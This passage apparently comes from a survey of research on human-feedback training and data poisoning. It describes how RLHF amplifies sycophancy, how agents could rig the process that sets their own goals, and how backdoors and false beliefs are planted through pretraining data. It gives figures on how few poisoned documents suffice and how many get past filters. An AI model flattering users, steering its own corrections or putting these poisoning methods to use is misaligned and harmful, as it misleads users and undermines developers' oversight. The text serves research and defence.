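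### Ratings with no preference behind them

A rater who changes their mind may have a weak preference, or none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish four cases:

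- With a *non-attitude*, the rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- With a *constructed preference*, the rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading it.
- A *genuine preference* is stable over time and across different wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common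 non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

People usually reply that such errors average out, as the careless clerk's flipped labels did, and the better answer does still win most comparisons. If 40% of labels are coin tosses and the rest favor the better answer 80% of the time, it wins 68% of comparisons, but the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. This matters if some topics are noisier than others. If labels about harm contain more coin tosses than labels about helpfulness, the reward model will understate differences in harm, and training will give up too much safety for a little more helpfulness.

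Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the errors are also biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new labels are better. A person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so strict raters may look reliable partly because their scores have no room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Checking for consistency also won't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

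Critics and defenders of noisy ratings could settle much of their disagreement by repeating a small share of items and checking whether raters who contradict themselves give the two answers equally often or favor one.

### How a liking for agreement becomes flattery

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn this preference into *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse users' beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

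In their analysis, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a user states something false, and the base model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, the model agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections score one point higher, agreement falls to 8% at $\beta = 1$. A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, but it can't make the model agree with false claims if the base model never does.

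Agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections if the log-odds of raters choosing them are positive on average. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is blatantly false. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so corrections score higher even though raters usually favoured agreement. A few comparisons with very clear answers can thus offset a mild bias towards agreement in many others, at least if the reward model fits the choices perfectly.

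To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that gave in and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. Giving in earned the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where giving in had earned more, the chosen response agreed with the user more often as the model wrote more responses. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced agreement.

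The effect has appeared in released products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. A thumbs-up button in a chat program collects ratings this way. If their suspicion is right, having somebody else rate the answers would help, although a rater can also favour an answer because it is kind to the user.

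They also propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with a one-point gap, $\lambda = 1$ would return agreement to 20%. The penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but it does not remove the sycophancy already in the base model. To apply it, the developer also has to detect agreement and know which claims are false, which requires a trusted check on the questions that raters get wrong.

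### Raters with aims of their own

So far the raters have answered sincerely, but some may care how the finished model behaves and choose their labels to influence it. The 55 raters who ranked the answers A, B, C could notice that B was winning. If they exaggerated their dislike of B by claiming to prefer C to it, B's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and their favorite, A, would win with 55%.

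A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by misreporting.

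They also prove that with $k$ raters, any method that prevents this (a strategyproof method) will in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Suppose one of ten raters values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. A method that always follows the first rater picks A, for an average of 0.1, when B would have given almost 1. A method that always chooses between the same two options does badly when no rater likes either of them.

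This is a worst case, and their proposed remedy, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, avoids it under extra assumptions. It uses each rater's labels to estimate how much that rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

Suppose five raters value formality at −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 0.2, so a method based on averages makes the model formal. If the first rater reports −10 instead of −3, the average drops to −1.2 and the model becomes informal. The median is 1 either way, so the exaggeration wouldn't change the result of a method based on medians. But if that rater's true value were −10, the median method would still make the model formal, and the group as a whole would be worse off.

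The remedy is only approximately strategyproof, because a rater can still gain by misreporting. That possible gain shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels each rater gives. Part of the bound on lost quality grows as $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, so ten times as many raters would each have to provide a hundred times as many labels to keep that part the same. The method also assumes that the developer can set each feature independently. That is doubtful for language models, where changing the formality may also change length or warmth.

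### Defending against flipped labels

An attacker who can reverse some preference labels has more freedom than a rater with a single vote. Recent defences concentrate on *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

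where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ limits how far training moves away from it. The margin $h$ plays the part of the gap in reward, so the model gives the label a probability of $P = \sigma(h)$. As with the mislabelled cats, a label pulls on the model with a force of $1-P$, so the labels that the model finds least plausible pull hardest.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add a noise term $\xi$ to each label, which lets the model explain a surprising label as corruption. The new loss is

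$$-\ln\sigma(h + \xi) + \lambda\,\xi, \qquad \xi \ge 0$$

The penalty $\lambda$ stops the model from explaining every label away. Minimising over $\xi$ gives $\xi = 0$ when $P$ is at least $1-\lambda$, so nothing changes for those labels. When $P$ is lower, the label's pull stays at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a label to which the model gives a 5% probability has a pull of 0.7 instead of 0.95. The method can't distinguish a false label from a true but surprising one, so it weakens both.

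Their full method also discourages unfamiliar and long answers. They prove that the method's error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ labels, about as fast as on clean data, if the total corruption barely grows with the dataset. If a fixed share of labels is corrupt, the error bound doesn't shrink. The proof also sets $\lambda$ so high that $\xi$ is always zero for rewards in the assumed range, so it shows that the rest of the method tolerates some corruption but doesn't show that the noise term helps.

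The experimental evidence for the noise term is modest. On an ordinary preference dataset, a model trained with plain DPO won 6.29% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4, after a correction for length. The noise term alone raised this to 7.04%, and the full method to 7.61%.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the harm from reversed labels without working out which labels are false. In the simplified models it analyses, reversing a label changes its effect on training by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. Developers can therefore calculate before training how much harm each reversal could do. If they believe an attacker has reversed at most $K$ labels, they delete the $K$ pairs with the largest potential effect. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less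 weight.

The guarantee limits how far each training step can depart from training on the full clean data, whichever $K$ labels the attacker chose. The limit is the sum of the error from deleting good data and the effect of any reversed labels that remain. The error from deletion alone can reach $4\beta K/N$. The guarantee is therefore loose against large attacks. With 30% of pairs deleted, this error can reach $1.2\beta$, compared with a maximum possible pull of $2\beta$ from a single pair.

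Yang and colleagues tested the method with 30% of 160,000 labels reversed, and measured how far each trained model's choices departed from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attack concentrated on the pairs with the largest effect, deletion reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case, because the attacker reversed the kind of pair that the method deletes. Against an attack aimed at a specific behaviour, deletion combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

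The method needs a good estimate of $K$. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer throws away good data. When the attacks were small, the loss of data and the added penalty could do more harm than the attack. The method also deletes the pairs whose answers differ most, which may be the ones honest raters find easiest to compare. As with the newsletter, checking a few of these influential labels would preserve information that is lost by deleting them all.

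### When the model influences its own ratings

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers written by the model being trained, so the model affects what its raters can teach it, much as the seal supplier did by choosing which tests to show. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied what happens when a model's better answers also contain something undesirable.

Researchers deliberately trained a model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1, another language model, then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, compared with 0.1% where only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%.

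The labels were reasonable judgments of quality, but a label records only which answer is better, not why, so the reward model learned to score answers higher for containing the word "AI" as well as for quality. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. When Hahm and colleagues instead generated 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the share rose from 20% to 60%. This procedure also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation.

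The problem occurred even without a biased reward model. Four outside reward models preferred answers without "AI" in matched pairs, but using these models to select answers still increased the word's use, because the answers that contained it were better. The problem also occurred in models other than the original. When the researchers trained two ordinary models using a reward model built from the skewed labels, use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a further test, the bias was amplified even when skewed pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise normal preference dataset. The bias was not amplified when the biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

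Existing defences reduced the bias but also lowered quality. Two specialised reward models kept the word's share to at most 59% and 67%, but the language models trained with them improved much less. A detector that looked for two distinct clusters of answers had a false positive rate of 56%.

Developers could address the problem more directly by showing raters pairs that separate quality from bias, such as the same answer with and without the word. GPT-4.1's preferences suggest that labels on such pairs would count against the bias. But a developer has to suspect a particular bias before writing these pairs, and political slant is much harder to remove from an answer than a single word. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

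*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that plans ahead while still learning what its goal is. In one example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and being a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother, even if there is a 1-point penalty for asking her, because 9 is still more than 1. Whether success is judged by banking or by medicine, the child has wasted a point and learned nothing it didn't already know.

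Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change, on average, which goal it ends up with. An agent in a riggable process may also avoid asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that hadn't asked treated the goals as equally likely. It went straight to the banker's money and expected a total reward of 4.9, but its reward under the correct goal was −0.1.

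An agent can gain by interfering with how its goal is chosen, even if the probability of each goal stays the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should try to win a chess game as white or as black, and the agent can secretly swap the goals beforehand. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent gains from the swap because it then has to lose the game it is playing, which is much easier than winning.

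They propose a stronger condition, that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts the agent cannot change. Asking a parent then gives the agent information about the goal without changing it. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, for example, the agent gains nothing by choosing whom to ask. Any learning process can meet the condition if its designers define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Their example is an instruction to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written.

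In the simplest form of RLHF, raters finish labelling before the reinforcement learning starts, so the model can't choose its actions to change those labels. The risk arises again when developers collect new ratings during training, or when an agent learns from the people it works with. The envelope is also hard to build. An agent can't observe what people would have said without its influence, and the designers must define in advance whose answer counts and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers who want to keep correcting an agent's goal therefore have to watch for the agent trying to influence the corrections.

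## Planted documents and the beliefs that training leaves

Most of the information in a language model comes from pretraining on text from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker can attempt *data poisoning* by planting false or harmful material there and hoping that developers will train on it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

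### A count and not a share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to give models a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (pieces of text) for each parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models. They judged success by how much the trigger raised the *perplexity* of a model's output, which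 measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

Models of every size acquired the backdoor from 250 planted documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The newsletter attacker had to match the number of honest copies, but clean text almost never contains a trigger, so almost all the evidence about what follows the trigger comes from the attacker. More clean text doesn't change that, though it could erode what the model has learned about the trigger, since all training adjusts the same parameters. However, Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples.

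They found the same pattern in two other tests. In the first, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of it. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

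Writing gibberish does little harm and is probably easy to learn, so a more complicated behaviour might take more documents to teach. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Backdoors that survive later training

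A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including some poisoned text. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's software.

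The attack survived. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up without the attacker's help, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. An attacker may need only one success, but counting any success in 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. An agent that issued the command 5% of the time would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time.

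The attack still worked occasionally at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The similarity doesn't independently confirm that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training text, because every model in the later study was trained on the same total amount of text. Neither study shows what happens above 13 billion parameters, though larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

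### Claims that compete with other text

A false claim about a real company differs from a trigger because other documents also describe the company. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

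For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this figure rose from 52.5% after clean pretraining to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the data, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. The amount of planted text again seems to matter more than its share of the data. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text was trained on about 260,000 tokens of it, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.001% was trained on about 520,000. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.2 percentage points. With ten times as much planted text, they shifted by 18.6 and 18.7 points. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much text overall but was no better protected, perhaps because few web pages compare the two companies directly.

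Clean instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, removed most of the effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's figure fell from 71.5% to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without planted text. Larger models lost more of the planted preference, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study larger models kept more of the backdoor. The difference may be because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about companies, but rarely includes an attacker's trigger.

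Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. For this kind of damage the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in a model's perplexity on clean text approximately follows

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They explain the law with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. For one such distribution of data, $a$ is 2/3 if the number of parameters grows in step with the data and 3/2 if data are plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would then cut the damage to about a twentieth in the first case and a thousandth in the second.

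### Defences

Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt lacked the trigger. A developer can't try every possible trigger, since there are about 140 trillion strings of just ten lower-case letters.

Filtering the data before training removes most planted text, but some gets through. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and passing them through a public data-cleaning process. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted ones, and the filters kept 5.5% of those. Together, these figures imply that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would put a planted comment in the final data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated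 software could do.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, as one would expect if it keeps the meaning. They suggested, but did not test, separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

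Other researchers are working on removing backdoors that have already got into a model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) concerns triggers that the developer doesn't know, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a form of "defensive poisoning". Souly and colleagues note that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

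### How deep an implanted belief goes

A model might repeat a planted claim without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined whether training can make a model treat a false claim like something it already knows. Safety researchers can use such models to study how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief.

For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The claims ranged from invented recent events, through subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), to egregious ones (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). They measured the depth of belief in three ways:

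- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use that figure when writing code for an oven, and the claim should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue with it over four turns.
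- *Internal representation* is whether the claim looks true inside the model. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Except for some of the egregious claims, the implanted beliefs did well on the first two measures. Reasoning for longer made almost no difference, and models changed position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Standard probes also classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with implanted claims among its examples, identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. Stating a claim in the prompt was much less effective than training. The model used the claim but often abandoned it when challenged.

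The model usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. This isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents that created a backdoor, because Slocum and colleagues were fine-tuning a finished model. Claims that the model had considered more probable beforehand were easier to implant, which is roughly consistent with Bayes' theorem. The model's response to repetition was much less Bayesian, because training on more documents kept strengthening the less plausible beliefs even though all 40,000 elaborated a single description and so the extra ones added no evidence.

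### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model noticed the warning and recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. It also made no difference to the model's beliefs whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing.

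One change that did prevent belief was training the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that the false account was true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. The longer warning had also summarised the false account, so seeing the account in advance can't explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues think the training probably changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

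### Learning from a source's record

Earlier work suggested that models can learn which sources to believe. In an experiment first released in 2023, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. They gave famous people random aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases. The data also included definitions that said whom each alias stood for, and each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. If a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, for example, the answer to what xyz did would be "queen".
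2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. These definitions were all correct, so any difference in how well the model learned from them had to come from the tags.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size and with the consistency of the tags. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of the reliable kind.

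When the researchers asked directly for the person's name, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, worked better than those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, but it means the first stage can't simply have taught the model to trust the reliable tag more than an unknown source.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to trust claims stated inside a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered up to 10,000 false claims, and each document followed a prompt that stated its claim inside the tag. They then put new claims in the tag and asked the model about them. They counted the model as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100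 claims and 86% after 10,000.

When challenged, models abandoned these beliefs more often than beliefs from training on a single claim. To look for hidden doubt, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in a readout of the model's activations. The readout was near zero for false claims inside the tag and higher for the same claims elsewhere in the prompt, so the model had not come to believe everything it read. Further training that rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the tag raised the belief rate. This increase is weak evidence of deeper belief, because the belief rate measures nearly the same behaviour that the training rewarded.

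Ordinary training also affects how models judge real sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that when models that process both images and text judge the credibility of news outlets, their judgments correlate with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covered only eight outlets, and the ratings are contested. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. This may be because web text shows much more clearly how often people mention a source than how often it was right.

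### Why a record can matter when a warning doesn't

In both experiments with tags, the tag helped the model predict other text. The reliable tag marked definitions that made later answers easier to predict, and Sutradhar and Roger's tag marked claims that made the next document easier to predict. Slocum and colleagues' warnings did not help the model in this way. The text below each warning still asserted the claim, and nothing else in the training data rewarded the model for disbelieving it. Because training adjusts a model to predict text, a model can understand the word "false" when someone asks about it and still learn the claim that follows it.

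The number of documents may explain part of the difference. For the more plausible claims, belief was already strong after 10,000 documents. If a warning removed three-quarters of each document's influence, 40,000 documents would have the effect of 10,000, and most test results would change little. Egregious claims needed more documents, so the same reduction would have a noticeable effect on them, which matches the results. But scores on one of the harder tests kept improving beyond 10,000 documents even for plausible claims, so a reduction that large should have noticeably affected those scores.

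The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, also affects what the model comes to believe. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates. At the lowest, the model believed its training claims only when they were in the tag. At the two higher rates, it also believed them without the tag. The same documents can therefore leave the model with either a rule that applies in one context or a general belief.

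An experiment could test this explanation by training a model on data where warnings reliably mark claims that conflict with other documents, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tags. If the explanation is right, warnings on new documents should then reduce the model's belief in their claims, and the effect should be easiest to see with a few thousand documents. Until someone shows that this works, a developer who knows that a document is false would do better to leave it out of the training data than to label it.

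Models can also neglect a warning in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the answer of a predictor with a stated reliability. Both moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated reliability was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct estimate of it. The two models made the second error, since the prompt gave them the predictor's reliability.

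### Attempts to poison AI training data

Some people are trying to corrupt training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project launched in January 2026 by people who regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. It asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code so that programs collecting training data will pick it up. An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore adds that AI companies may find the material easy to filter out.

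A Reddit group posts invented news for the same programs to collect. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), and its falsehoods once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide companies similarly tried to influence AI answers by spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers.

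These reports document effects on search answers, and none shows that a trained model absorbed the falsehoods. DuckDuckGo's summary is part of a search engine, and Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* notes that the company uses models from suppliers such as Google and OpenAI instead of building its own. A false page that a system retrieves can change its answer without changing the model.

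If all 46,000 followers posted a thousand words each, they would produce about 60 million tokens, or 0.0006% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. Under Halder and colleagues' law, such a small share would probably do little general damage. But it is more than a hundred times the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so if enough of it got past the filters, it might affect a narrow subject on which little else has been written. The claim that a president has died is a poor choice because a huge number of other documents contradict it.

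Poisoning training data may harm people the activists don't mean to harm. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their makers filter and review the data, while models for hospitals, banks and government agencies often depend on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

When a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood, a user can test where it came from by asking again with web search turned off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot probably got it from a page it retrieved. If the claim remains, and an earlier version of the model trained before the falsehood was posted doesn't make it, training is the more likely cause.

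## Claims met in use that contradict what a language model knows

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a web page can change a chatbot's answers. He posted an article on his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", that ranked him first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Pierre-Louis interviewed him about the results. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking as fact. Germain also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

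A Business Insider reporter then tried to outdo Germain with a page about a later contest in Paris, but failed. Germain thinks this was because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including the BBC article in which he explained that it was false.

In May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. The old wording covered attempts to make pages rank highly, according to Search Engine Land. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google called the change a clarification of existing rules. Google can act only on manipulation it detects, so a model still needs a way to judge the pages that get through.

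Germain's claim contradicted nothing the models had learned, since nobody had ranked hot-dog-eating journalists before. In other cases, a model has learned something that it can check a page against. In May 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, say that the model behind this advice had learned information in training that contradicted it. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between the text a model is reading and what it learned in training.

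### Why a fixed rule falls short

A model that looks things up has two possible answers to a question, one from the page and one from its own memory. Most methods choose between them by a rule that developers fix in advance, such as always following the page. Pham Van and Tran work out what this costs. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share $\pi$ of the pages are right, and a rule scores $S(1)$ on right pages and $S(0)$ on wrong ones, its average score is

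$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

Plotted against $\pi$, this is a straight line.

Suppose a model is sure of its own answer to half of all questions, and is right on 90% of those whether or not the page is right. Three possible rules would score as follows on 100 questions:

| Pages that are right | Always follow the page | Own answer when sure, otherwise the page | Own answer when sure, otherwise no answer | Best of the three |
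|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −60 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 40 | 100 |

Each rule's score is a straight line in $\pi$, so it changes by the same amount from row to row. The best score rises by 10 and then by 50, so its graph bends upwards. For any set of rules, the best attainable score at each $\pi$ is the highest of their lines there, which makes it a convex curve. To stay on the curve, a developer has to know roughly what share of the pages are right and change the rule when that share changes.

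The result doesn't prove that every fixed rule loses somewhere, because one rule would be best at every $\pi$ if some sign always revealed which answer was right. The proof also assumes that right pages look the same from one setting to the next, and that wrong pages do too. If attackers learn to write more convincing false pages, a rule's whole line moves.

AdaCAD, a method from 2025, adjusts to each conflict without an estimate of $\pi$, but its measure of conflict can't show whether the model's memory or the page is wrong. It compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the page, and the more they differ, the further it shifts the answer towards the page. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10% from memory, and the reverse after reading a page. AdaCAD's measure of the difference is then 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shift raises "Lyon" from 90%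 to about 99%. The measure would also be 0.53 if the model had favoured "Lyon" from memory and "Paris" after reading the page, so it is the same whether a false page contradicts a true memory or a true page corrects a false one.

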